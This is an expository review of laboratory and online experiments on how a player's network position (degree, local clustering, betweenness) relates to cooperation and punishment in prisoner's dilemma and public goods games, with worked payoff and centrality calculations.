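# Degree, local clustering and betweenness as predictors of individual behaviour in social dilemmas

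## The games, the three measures and what it means for position to predict behaviour

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, but all are better off if everyone cooperates. Pollution is a familiar example. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, point out that smog and acid rain mostly harm people near the source, so each polluter's choice affects a limited set of others, who have neighbours of their own. Researchers model this by placing the players on a network, in which some pairs are linked. Linked players are neighbours, and a player's choice affects neighbours first, or only them.

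Players in a network usually differ in position. One may have ten neighbours and another two. One may belong to a group whose members are all linked to one another, while another is the only connection between two such groups. Degree, local clustering and betweenness measure these differences, and experiments have tested whether they explain how much a player cooperates and how readily that player punishes those who do not.

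### The two games

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) defines it by four payoffs: the reward R that each player earns when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, the temptation T for a player who defects on a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff S for that cooperator, with T > R > P > S. One early network experiment, described in the survey *Networks in the laboratory* (Choi, Gallo and Kariv, 2015), set T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 4) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each earns 1, when both could have earned 4 by cooperating.

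If the two players meet only once, theory predicts that both defect. Repetition changes this because each can make cooperation depend on what the other did before. Perc and colleagues give a threshold for tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In a population split evenly between tit-for-tat players and players who always defect, tit-for-tat earns more when the chance of another round exceeds (T + P − S − R)/(T − S), which is 0.4 for the payoffs above. In experiments, people cooperate more when further rounds are more likely.

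On a network, each player plays this game with every neighbour and adds up the points, but usually makes one choice that applies to all neighbours. Without that restriction, the network would reduce to unrelated two-person games, as *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) explains. The restriction also means that a player who defects to punish one neighbour hurts the neighbours who cooperated. Gallo and colleagues call this "action punishment". "Network punishment", which means cutting the link with a defector or refusing to form one, affects only the defector, but players can use it only where the experimenter lets links change.

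The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups and to partial cooperation. Each player receives an endowment, puts some of it into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among all members, whatever each of them gave. van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues (2018), in *Centrality and Cooperation in Networks*, gave each of five players 50 points and paid every player 0.6 of a point for each point in the fund, so that player i, who contributes $x_i$, earns

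$$50 - x_i + 0.6\sum_j x_j .$$

If all five players contribute everything, each earns 150. If nobody contributes, each earns 50. If one player keeps their 50 points while the other four contribute theirs, that player earns 170 and the others earn 120 each. Each point contributed lowers the contributor's own earnings by 0.4 and returns 3 to the group as a whole. Some experiments add a stage of costly punishment, in which a player can give up points to reduce another player's earnings.

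A network can enter this game by several routes. Suri and Watts let a contribution benefit only the contributor and the contributor's neighbours, with the payoff

$$e - c_i + \frac{a}{k+1}\sum_{j \in \Gamma(i)} c_j ,$$

where e is the endowment, $c_i$ the contribution of player i, a the multiplier, k the number of neighbours and $\Gamma(i)$ the player together with those neighbours. van Leeuwen and colleagues instead let a contribution reach everyone whom a chain of links joins to the contributor, however long the chain. In other experiments the links determine who can watch whom, or who can punish whom.

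The effect of having more neighbours depends on the game's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, if every neighbour cooperates, a player with four neighbours earns 16 by cooperating and 20 by defecting, while a player with two neighbours earns 8 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. Cooperating loses a player one point per neighbour, so the player with four neighbours loses twice as much. In a public goods game where each contributed point returns 0.6 to the contributor and to every neighbour, a contributor loses 0.4 per point however many neighbours they have. The total return on that point is 3 if the contributor has four neighbours and 1.8 if they have two. Having more neighbours therefore increases a player's own loss from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but increases only the benefit to others in the public goods game. A finding about well-connected players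 in prisoner's dilemmas need not carry over to public goods games.

### The three measures in a five-player network

Degree is the number of neighbours a player has.

Local clustering is the share of possible links among a player's neighbours that exist. A player with n neighbours has n(n − 1)/2 possible links among them. The measure is 1 if all the neighbours are linked to each other and 0 if none are. It is undefined for a player with only one neighbour, so analysts must drop such players or assign them a value by convention.

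Betweenness is how often a player lies on the shortest paths between other players. For every pair of other players j and k, count the shortest paths between them, $\sigma_{jk}$, and the number of those that pass through player i, $\sigma_{jk}(i)$. Betweenness adds up the shares:

$$B(i) = \sum_{j<k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}} .$$

If only one shortest path connects a pair of players, every player between them on that path receives one point. If k shortest paths of two steps connect the pair, each of the k players in between receives 1/k of a point, as *Betweenness Centrality in Some Classes of Graphs* (2014) sets out.

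This raw score grows with the size of the network. *Extremal Properties of Complex Networks* (Barmpoutis and Murray, 2011) gives the usual normalised version, which divides by the number of pairs of other players, (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 in a network of N players, and so runs from 0 to 1. The centre of a star, a network whose only links join one player to all the others, scores 1. Published figures depend on which version is used. In a group of 12, a player can lie between 55 pairs, so a raw score of 5.5 is a normalised score of 0.1, and a regression coefficient per raw point is 1/55 of the coefficient on the normalised scale. Some formulas, including those in *Theoretical relations between basic centrality measures in real-world networks* (Tuzhilin, 2026), count each pair in both directions, which doubles the raw score.

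Van Leeuwen and colleagues used a five-player network to study votes to exclude a group member. Player C is linked to the other four, N, W, S and E. N and W are also linked to each other, as are S and E.

C has four neighbours, so its degree is 4. Two of the six pairs of neighbours, N–W and S–E, are linked, so C's clustering is 2/6, or 1/3. Betweenness uses the same six pairs, since C's neighbours are the only other players. N–W and S–E are connected directly, so they add nothing to C's betweenness. Each of the other four pairs, N–S, N–E, W–S and W–E, has one shortest path, which runs through C. C's raw betweenness is therefore 4, and its normalised betweenness is 4/6, or 0.67.

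N has two neighbours, C and W, who are linked to each other, so its degree is 2 and its clustering is 1. Its betweenness is 0 because no two players need N to reach one another. W, S and E have the same values.

| Player | Degree | Local clustering | Betweenness (raw) | Betweenness (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| N, W, S, E | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Barmpoutis and Murray remark that only players with a single neighbour have zero betweenness. N, with two neighbours, is a counterexample. Any player whose neighbours all have links with one another scores zero, because a path that enters and leaves through two of those neighbours could always skip the player.)

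### Why an effect of one measure is easily credited to another

If C contributes less to the fund than the others do, an analyst could report that high degree lowers contributions, that low clustering does, or that high betweenness does. The data would fit each explanation equally well, because in this network a player who differs from the rest on one measure differs on all three. Observing more groups of five would make the difference between C and the others more certain, but it wouldn't help the analyst choose between the explanations.

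Tuzhilin uses an exact count that ties the three measures together. A player with degree d and clustering c is the middle of d(d − 1)(1 − c) shortest paths of two steps, counting both directions. For C this is 4 × 3 × 2/3 = 8, or four pairs of neighbours. Each pair adds to the player's betweenness because the two have no direct link and the player is on a shortest path between them. A pair adds 1 if it has no other common neighbour and a fraction if it does. The player's betweenness is the sum of these amounts and the contributions from longer shortest paths through the player. So at a given clustering below 1, players with more neighbours tend to have higher betweenness, and at a given degree, players with higher clustering have fewer pairs to stand between. In a regression that includes all three measures, the coefficient on betweenness therefore has to come from the remaining variation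 in how many alternative routes a player's neighbours have and in the longer paths.

Large comparisons of real networks are consistent with the algebra, at least for degree and betweenness. Oldham, Fulcher and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and differences between centrality measures across distinct classes of networks*, computed 17 centrality measures, including degree and betweenness, in 212 networks and found that the measures were mostly positively correlated. *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2025) reports that 97% of their average correlations exceed 0.5. For social networks, *Identifying Node Role in Social Network Based on Multiple Indicators* lists a correlation of 0.77 between degree and betweenness. In the same source, the density of links around a player, which is close to local clustering, has weaker correlations of −0.07 with degree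 and −0.23 with betweenness. An analyst will therefore often find it easier to separate clustering from degree than to separate betweenness from degree.

How far the measures agree depends on the network. Oldham and colleagues found weaker agreement in networks made of distinct groups, and they draw a network in which the player with the highest betweenness has the lowest degree. The same happens when a ninth player joins two fully linked groups of four through one link to each group. The ninth player has degree 2, the lowest in the network, and clustering 0, but has betweenness 16 because it lies between every pair with one member in each group. The two players linked to the ninth have degree 4 and betweenness 15, and everyone else has degree 3 and betweenness 0. Unlike the five-player network, networks like this let an experimenter test whether players respond to having many neighbours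 or to standing between others.

Average betweenness has a different problem. In a small network with many links it says almost nothing beyond how many links there are. To see why, take two players at distance d, meaning that the shortest path between them has d steps. Every shortest path between them has d − 1 players in the middle, so the shares that this pair hands out always add up to d − 1. Summing over all pairs gives

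$$\sum_i B(i) = \sum_{j<k} \left(d_{jk} - 1\right).$$

Neighbours are at distance 1 and add nothing to total betweenness. If every unlinked pair has a common neighbour, each such pair is at distance 2 and adds 1, so the total equals the number of missing links. Barmpoutis and Murray prove that this is the lowest total possible for a connected network with the same number of players and links. The five-player network has ten pairs and six links, so its total is 4, all of which belongs to C. A group of 12 has 66 pairs, so with 40 links its total is 26, an average of about 2.2 per player. Rearranging the 40 links changes only how the total is distributed among the players, as long as every unlinked pair still has a common neighbour.

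Barmpoutis and Murray also generated random networks of 40 players and found that the average distance was almost at its minimum once a quarter of all possible links were present. Smaller groups need to be denser for this to hold. If each link in a group of 12 exists with probability one half, about 6% of the unlinked pairs have no common neighbour, compared with about half at a probability of one quarter. In a dense group, then, a rise in average betweenness just reflects a loss of links. This matters most where players can cut links with defectors. Groups with a lot of defection may lose more links and so show higher average betweenness. An analyst who pools the groups could then find that betweenness is correlated with defection even if no player ever reacted to being between others.

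### Four ways for position and behaviour to go together

Position predicts behaviour if knowing a player's place in the network improves a guess about what the player will do. Four processes can make position predictive, and they have different implications for anyone who wants to change behaviour by changing the network.

Position can change incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the player with four neighbours gives up four points by cooperating, while a player with two neighbours gives up two. In the experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, the incentive comes from the vote. If the others exclude C, they also cut N and W off from S and E, so they have a reason to tolerate low contributions from C.

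Position can also change what players see and experience, even when their incentives are the same. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when others have cooperated more. If all five players in the example start by cooperating and S then defects, C and E see it at once, but N and W, who have no link with S, do not. If C responds by defecting, that single choice also affects N and W, who may defect in turn. Defection can spread from S to N and W only through C. Suri and Watts describe two versions of this idea. In a clustered neighbourhood, a player's neighbours also react to one another and may reinforce each other's cooperation. Cooperation might also spread along chains of links to people further away. Suri and Watts add that conditional cooperation leads to defection as easily as to cooperation, so an argument that clustering helps must assume that people start out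 cooperating.

Behaviour can also affect position. Gallo and colleagues start their groups of 12 with every link present, so in the opening round all players have degree 11, clustering 1 and betweenness 0. Every later difference in position comes from players' choices to cut, keep or form links. Suppose five players start with all ten links. E defects, and N and W cut their links with E while C and S keep theirs. E now has degree 2, N and W have 3, and C and S have 4. N and W can each reach E through either C or S, so the pairs N–E and W–E each add half a point to the betweenness of C and half a point to that of S. C and S end with betweenness 1 and everyone else with 0. An analyst who looked only at the final network would find that the defector has the fewest neighbours and the tolerant players are the most central, but neither low degree nor high betweenness caused their behaviour.

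Finally, a personal trait can shape both position and behaviour. A trusting or outgoing person may form more links and also contribute more. Well-connected people would then tend to contribute more, even though giving a distrustful person more links would not change what they contribute. Gallo and colleagues ended their sessions with a test of attitudes to risk and a standard survey question about trust. An analyst can use these to check for some such traits, but the relevant one may not have been measured.

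Whether these last two processes are possible depends on how the player came to hold the position. An assigned position is one the experimenter gives a player, usually at random. An emergent position results from players' own choices to make, keep or cut links. Choi and colleagues think evidence on networks has lagged behind theory mainly because it is hard to establish cause when real networks keep changing, partly in response to behaviour, and complete records of them are rare. Imposing a network in the laboratory avoids these problems. If a random draw decides who sits in C's place and the links then stay fixed, behaviour cannot have created the position. A trait such as trust could explain the pattern only if the draw happened to put people with that trait in certain positions, which is a real risk when there are few networks. But if players may cut links after the first round, even a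 randomly assigned position soon becomes emergent.

Random assignment does not rule out incentives or experience as explanations, and it does not separate the measures, because whoever is assigned to C gets all of C's properties at once. Going further depends on the design of the experiment. A difference in first-round choices cannot come from experience in the game, because players have not yet seen anyone else act. Experimenters can also hold one measure constant, as Suri and Watts did when they gave every player five neighbours and varied only how those neighbours were connected. Or they can choose a network in which two measures predict different behaviour. Choi and colleagues describe one, from a game in which equilibrium effort depends on Bonacich centrality, which counts all walks through the network that start at a player and gives longer walks less weight.

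The number of independent observations also limits what an experiment can establish. Players in one network react to each other, so five people in a group are not five independent pieces of evidence about position. Gallo and colleagues recruited 384 students, 96 for each version of their experiment, which gave them eight independent networks per version.

Players can respond directly only to what they know, so it is useful to check what each experiment showed them. Degree is nearly always visible, since players see their neighbours and can count them. Clustering depends on links among those neighbours, and betweenness on the whole network. In the experiment by Suri and Watts, each player saw five neighbours and their contributions, so, as they note, every position in every network looked the same to the player. Participants in the experiment by Gallo and colleagues saw their neighbours and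 those neighbours' last five actions, but not the overall structure. If betweenness predicts behaviour there, it cannot be because players know that they stand between others. The association must come from something they experience, such as their earnings or their neighbours' behaviour, or from their own earlier choices or a trait they brought with them.

Information about the network does make some difference when players have it. Choi and colleagues report an experiment by Gallo and Yan in which groups played a prisoner's dilemma with changeable links, and some groups could see the full network. Mouse tracking showed that players used the network display. Overall cooperation did not rise, but where players could also see everyone's past actions, cooperators used the display to find one another and form a community that kept defectors out.

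## Degree: 1,229 people on a lattice and on a network with hubs

Degree is the simplest of the three measures, and theorists had a definite prediction about it before anyone tested it on many people. In computer simulations from the mid-2000s, cooperation lasted longer on networks where a few players, the hubs, had far more neighbours than most. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, found this in every dilemma they studied. The hubs in such simulations mostly end up cooperating, so if people behaved like simulated players, a person in a hub's position should cooperate more than a person with two neighbours.

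### Why simulated hubs become lasting cooperators

Simulated players either cooperate or defect with all their neighbours, add up the payoffs, and from time to time copy a neighbour who earned more. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) uses a typical version of these rules. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T (more than 1) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Half of the 5,000 players start as cooperators. After each round, every player picks one neighbour at random and may copy that neighbour's choice if the neighbour earned more. The chance of copying rises with the difference in earnings.

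When T = 1.5, a hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 25 by cooperating and 37.5 by defecting. A player with four neighbours earns at most 6, by defecting against four cooperators. The hub therefore earns more than its poorly connected neighbours whatever it does, so they copy it and it does not copy them.

If a hub cooperates, its neighbours become cooperators and its earnings rise towards 50. If it defects, its neighbours become defectors and its earnings fall towards 0, because nobody is left to exploit. Even a cooperator with four neighbours may then earn more than the hub, and the hub may copy it. As a result, only cooperation lasts at a hub. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, found that permanent cooperators form a single cluster containing the hubs on networks with very unequal degrees, but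 several separate clusters on networks with similar degrees.

In this mechanism a hub earns more because it plays more games. Masuda showed that this matters by charging every player a cost h for each link. The cost does not change what a player gains by defecting, but it can make extra neighbours a burden. With h = 0.6, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 25 of them cooperating, earns 25 − 30 = −5, while a defector with four neighbours, two of them cooperating, earns 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so the hub now copies the defector. In Masuda's simulations the reversal came at about h = 0.24, roughly a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation. At h = 0.3 the networks with hubs still had more cooperation than a network where everyone had eight neighbours, but only for T up to 1.4. At h = 1 they had lost this advantage. The cost made no difference on the network with equal degrees, because everyone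 paid the same.

How payoffs are counted matters as much. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) reports that when players compare earnings per neighbour instead of totals, the least connected players lead. Cooperators still reach the hubs but keep losing them to defectors. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (2009) finds that cooperation on networks with hubs rises sharply if a cooperator splits one fixed cost among all neighbours instead of paying it again for each.

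Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in their review *Evolutionary game theory*, found that unequal degrees help cooperation most in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. A cooperator in that game earns something from every neighbour, so a cooperating hub gains from its many links whatever its neighbours do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns nothing from defectors or loses, and the effect is weaker and depends on how players choose their next move. If they always copy the neighbour with the highest earnings, cooperation is greatest on moderately unequal networks. If they instead choose the best reply to their neighbours' last choices, the network has almost no effect, because defecting is the best reply however many neighbours a player has.

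The prediction about hubs thus assumes that people compare total earnings, copy whoever earns more, and pay little or nothing to keep a link.

### The experiment

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) tested the prediction in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, who all played at the same time through a web page. They placed 625 on a 25 by 25 lattice whose opposite edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours, and the other 604 on a network where students had between 2 and 16 neighbours. A random draw assigned each student's position, and therefore their degree. Other researchers have since rerun the experiment with language models as the players.

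Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other outcome gave 0. These are Masuda's payoffs with T = 10/7, or about 1.43, and with free links. Simulations had predicted a high level of cooperation with these payoffs, especially on the network with hubs. The instructions referred to the two choices only by colours and never mentioned a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players had 20 seconds to make one choice that applied to all their neighbours. If the time ran out, the computer chose for them, repeating their last choice nine times out of ten. The students made about 90% of the choices themselves.

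In the first phase, which lasted 51 rounds, players kept the same neighbours. In the second, which lasted 59 rounds, they kept the same number of neighbours but met different people each round, so they could not build up cooperation with particular people or respond to their defection. All the students played the phases in this order, so the difference between the phases may partly reflect experience.

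In the first phase, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40%, then slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. Cooperation started the second phase at the low level it had reached by the end of the first. Individual players varied a great deal. A few cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, a sizable group in less than 20%, and most fell in between. A statistical comparison found no difference in this spread between the two networks either.

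### Cooperation by number of neighbours

The two networks could have the same average cooperation even if hubs cooperated more and everyone else a little less. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues therefore compared players with different degrees within the network of 604 and found no significant trend. In the first phase, cooperation rates did not differ significantly among players with two, three and four neighbours. Cooperation may have fallen with degree among these players, mainly in the second phase, but the decline did not continue at higher degrees.

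The comparison is much less informative about hubs. The researchers made the number of players with k neighbours proportional to $k^{-2.7}$, which gives about 345 players with two neighbours, 115 with three, 53 with four and only 17 with ten or more. Each individual high degree had only one to four players. Individual cooperation rates might have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which would fit the wide spread the researchers describe. The average for 345 players would then have a standard error of about 1 point, and the average for three players about 14 points. Even the average for all 17 of the best connected players would have a standard error of 6 points, so a true difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

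Simulated hubs settle on cooperation and stay there, while the students as a whole ended at about 30% cooperation. If all the hubs had cooperated in most rounds, their average would have stood out even with 17 players. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against hubs as lasting cooperators, but it can't exclude a modest effect of degree in either direction. Its network was also less extreme than the simulated ones, since its largest hub had 16 neighbours and a hub among Masuda's 5,000 players can have hundreds.

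### A rule that depends on one's own last choice

To find out why the network made so little difference, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues looked at what preceded each choice. A player's own choice in the previous round and the share of their neighbours who had cooperated both predicted what the player did next. They fitted a straight line to the chance of cooperating against that share, separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. The values at the ends of those lines are as follows.

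| Network and player's last choice | Chance of cooperating if no neighbour cooperated | Chance of cooperating if all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Network with hubs, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Network with hubs, defected | 31% | 28% |

Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, which is ordinary conditional cooperation. Players on the lattice who had just defected were less likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated, as if they were exploiting them, while defectors on the network with hubs hardly reacted. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation, and it also appeared when they looked separately at players with two, three and four neighbours.

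The researchers checked the rule by moving each player's whole sequence of choices to a random position in the network, a million times. The response to neighbours disappeared, so it was not an accident of the analysis. The gap between players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected remained, as the researchers expected, because the shuffling leaves each player's own sequence intact. The gap therefore need not come from mood, and lasting differences between people could produce much of it. Suppose half the players cooperate in 60% of rounds and the other half in 10%, and nobody reacts to anything. Someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be from the first half, so players will cooperate 53% of the time after cooperating and 25% of the time after defecting. The response to neighbours is the better established part of the rule.

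The researchers compared the highest earnings each player could see among cooperating neighbours with the highest among defecting neighbours. The difference did not help to predict the player's next choice. The hub mechanism requires people to copy whoever earns more, which these students did not do.

To hide how many neighbours each student had, the screen showed earnings adjusted for degree. If a neighbour with two links had earned 10, a player with five links saw (10 / 2) × 5 = 25. Players therefore could not see a hub's larger total. This matters because hubs also have no advantage in simulations where players compare earnings per neighbour. The experiment shows that people ignored differences in earnings per neighbour, but it did not test whether they would also have ignored a neighbour who visibly earned eight times as much as they did.

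### Why degree drops out of this rule

In this game, degree multiplies the amounts at stake but leaves their ratio unchanged. The table shows what players with different numbers of neighbours earn when half of their neighbours cooperate.

| Neighbours | Of whom cooperate | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Gain from defecting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.7 |
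| 4 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 56 | 80 | 24 | 0.7 |

A player with 16 neighbours gains eight times as much by defecting as a player with two. The best-connected players did not defect detectably more than others, as they should have if people had responded to the absolute gain. A person who responds instead to the share of neighbours who cooperate is in the same situation in all three rows.

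The fitted lines are enough to account for the first part of the decline. Let x be the share of players who cooperate on the lattice, and assume that everyone's neighbours cooperate at that same rate. Cooperation stops changing when

$$x = x\,(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 - x)(0.350 - 0.149x),$$

where the first term stands for players who cooperated last time and the second for players who defected. The solution is 37%. The lines for the network with hubs give 39%. Both are close to the 40% to which cooperation quickly fell, and neither calculation uses the number of neighbours. The slow slide from 40% to 30% needs something else, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute it to conditional cooperators who gradually gave up and became defectors.

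### When each neighbour adds a cost

Two years later, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found that the number of neighbours can matter a great deal. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Evolutionary theory predicts that cooperation lasts on a fixed network only if b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours.

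A ring in which everyone has two neighbours shows where the condition comes from. Where a row of cooperators meets a row of defectors, only the two players at the border have neighbours of both kinds, so only they can change by copying. The border cooperator's neighbours are a cooperator who earns 2(b − c) and a defector who earns b. The border defector's neighbours are a cooperator who earns b − 2c and a defector who earns 0. In both cases the cooperating neighbour earns more if b is greater than 2c. With b = 60 and c = 10, the border cooperator compares 100 with 60 and the border defector compares 40 with 0, so cooperation spreads. If b falls to 20, both comparisons are ties.

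Rand and colleagues first tested this with 109 Yale students in 13 sessions of 50 rounds, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation declined when the experimenters reshuffled players' places on the ring every round, but not when players kept their places. It was significantly lower with reshuffling than without over the second half of the session.

Their second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for 15 rounds. It crossed two, four and six neighbours with benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6, keeping c at 10 points per neighbour. The ratio exceeded the number of neighbours in three of the nine combinations, which were two neighbours with a ratio of 4 or 6 and four neighbours with a ratio of 6. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in these three combinations but kept falling in the other six. Combinations where the ratio equalled the number of neighbours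 did no better than those where it was smaller. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for b/c, so a high ratio alone did not explain it. Repeated play with the same neighbours did not explain it either, since players in all nine combinations had that.

Where the condition held, the share of cooperating neighbours was about 14 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. Elsewhere the difference was close to zero. Clustering among cooperators protects their earnings. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators where the condition failed, but not where it held.

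This experiment and the Spanish one disagree about the lattice. Rand and colleagues extend their condition to any prisoner's dilemma by replacing b/c with

$$\frac{P + S - R - T}{R + S - P - T},$$

which for payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 is 17/3, or 5.67. That exceeds the lattice's four neighbours, so cooperation should have lasted there. Rand and colleagues reply that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once and that high-school students may have experimented more. Chance seems an unlikely explanation for similar declines in two networks of 600 people. Experimentation is more plausible, because cooperators who switch to defection for no visible reason break up the clusters. In the second experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperators surrounded by cooperators still switched to defection 5.1% of the time where the condition held. At that rate, the theory requires a ratio of 4.99 for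 four neighbours instead of 4. A somewhat higher rate among the students in Aragón would have pushed the requirement past 5.67.

Most earlier experiments that found no benefit from fixed networks did not meet the condition. For example, Rand and colleagues calculate an effective ratio of 2.67 for Suri and Watts's public goods game, in which each player had five neighbours.

### Adding costly punishment

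Punishment might rescue cooperation if too many neighbours make it collapse. Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, with 225 students at two Chinese universities who played 50 rounds with two neighbours each. The neighbours changed every round in one version and stayed the same in the other two. In one of those two, players could also choose to punish instead of cooperating or defecting. A player who punished lost 1 point, and the punished player lost 4.

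The median player cooperated in 4% of rounds with changing neighbours and in 38% with fixed ones. When players with fixed neighbours could also punish, the median was 37%. Players punished in about 7% of rounds, mostly instead of defecting, and the option to punish reduced median earnings per round from 1.52 to 0.58. Li and colleagues suggest that players saw punishment more as an attack than as a call to cooperate. With four fixed neighbours, the median player cooperated in only 9.0% of rounds, and in 9.4% when punishment was possible.

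A player who cooperates instead of defecting in this game gives up 2 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gains 4, a ratio of 2. With four neighbours, the ratio is below the number of neighbours, so the condition fails, and cooperation was rare. With two neighbours, the ratio only equals the number of neighbours, yet cooperation persisted and rose slightly after the tenth round. In the online experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperation was no higher when the two were equal than when the ratio was lower. The threshold is therefore a rough guide at best. Li and colleagues ran only two sessions of each version, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap in cooperation between two neighbours and four.

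### When the number of neighbours matters

The cost of cooperating explains much of the difference between these experiments. In the game that Rand and colleagues used, a cooperator pays for every neighbour, including those who defect. Suppose two linked players cooperate while everyone around them defects, with b = 40 and c = 10. Each receives 40 from the other. With two neighbours, each pays 20 and gains 20 overall. With four, each breaks even, and with six, each loses 20. A small group of cooperators can therefore persist among defectors only if its members have few other neighbours. In the Aragón experiment, a cooperator among defectors earned 0, the same as a defector among defectors. One cooperating partner was therefore enough to give any player a positive payoff, whether that player had two neighbours or 16.

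The number of neighbours therefore matters when cooperation costs something per neighbour and cooperators depend on a few partners for their return. It matters much less when cooperating with a defector costs nothing extra and people respond to the share of neighbours who cooperate. Rand and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that groups with fewer links per person cooperate more, but everyone on a given ring had the same degree, so these results cannot show that better connected people within a group cooperate less. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did vary degree within a network, but with payoffs under which it was unlikely to matter much. None of the three experiments placed hubs in a game where every link adds a cost, which is where a person's own degree would have the best chance of predicting their behaviour.

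## Local clustering: 24-player networks in which everyone has five neighbours

Two players may each have five neighbours but differ in whether those neighbours are all linked to one another or not linked at all. Suri and Watts gave every player five neighbours and varied only the links among those neighbours and beyond them, so differences in degree could not explain their results.

### Why clustering should help

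Cooperation is usually expected to last longer where a player's neighbours are also linked to each other, because of conditional cooperation. Suppose A has neighbours B and C, and all three tend to match what they see. If B and C are linked, a generous choice by B encourages both A and C, and C's response then encourages A again. If they are not linked, C never sees B's choice and responds to people A has no contact with, some of whom may defect.

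Evolutionary theorists expect the same for a different reason, which Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011) explain and test in *The topological issues of cooperation*. Their simulated players copy their most successful neighbour, so players at the edge of a block of cooperators can copy the successful cooperators further in, as on a ring. Links among neighbours are supposed to help such blocks form. The researchers swapped links to change clustering without changing how many neighbours each player had. When half the players started as cooperators, the most ordered networks ended with more cooperation than completely random ones, but cooperation often did not rise steadily with clustering in between. When only 10% started as cooperators, cooperation died out more often on the ordered networks.

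Cooperators can also be neighbours without any local clustering. On the rings that Rand and colleagues used, clustering is 0 for a player with two neighbours, 0.5 with four and 0.6 with six, but blocks of cooperators survived most easily with two. Degree and clustering changed together, so the results do not separate their effects.

### Five layouts

Suri and Watts recruited players from a panel of 152 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game had 24 players and lasted ten rounds. In every round a player received 10 points, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each of the five neighbours, so the contributor lost 0.6 on every point contributed. Each player earned 24 points in a round if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed. A player who kept everything while all five neighbours contributed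 everything earned 30.

The researchers began with four separate cliques, groups of six in which everyone is linked to everyone else. To join two cliques, they removed one link from each and linked the two players who had lost a neighbour in one clique to the two in the other, so that everyone still had five neighbours. Repeating this around all four cliques produced a cycle, and swapping four more pairs of links at random produced what they call a small world. The last network was random, again with five neighbours for everyone.

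| Layout | Average clustering | Average distance between connected players | Games with human players only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Paired cliques | 0.80 | 1.81 | 3 |
| Cycle | 0.60 | 2.54 | 8 |
| Small world | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 |
| Random | 0.09 | 2.01 | 4 |

(The cycle has more games because two of them had unusually high contributions, which made its average imprecise.)

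Average contributions fell over the ten rounds along nearly the same curve in all five layouts. Suri and Watts compared the layouts separately in each round and found no significant difference (the smallest p-value was 0.17, in round 8). Contributions tended to stay high in games where they started high, but the starting level could not depend on the layout, because players saw only their neighbours' contributions. When Suri and Watts shifted the curves to a common starting point, the small gaps between them shrank further. The distributions of individual contributions were also similar.

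An earlier experiment by Cassar (2007), with 18 players in a prisoner's dilemma, reported significant differences between layouts. Suri and Watts point out that those differences were about as large in the first 20 of the 80 rounds as at the end. The effect of clustering was also no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the session.

Four games per layout are too few to detect small effects, though. If whole-game averages had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two layouts would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a true difference of one point out of ten would usually go undetected. The 23 games also had 552 places, filled from a panel of 152 people, so many people played several times.

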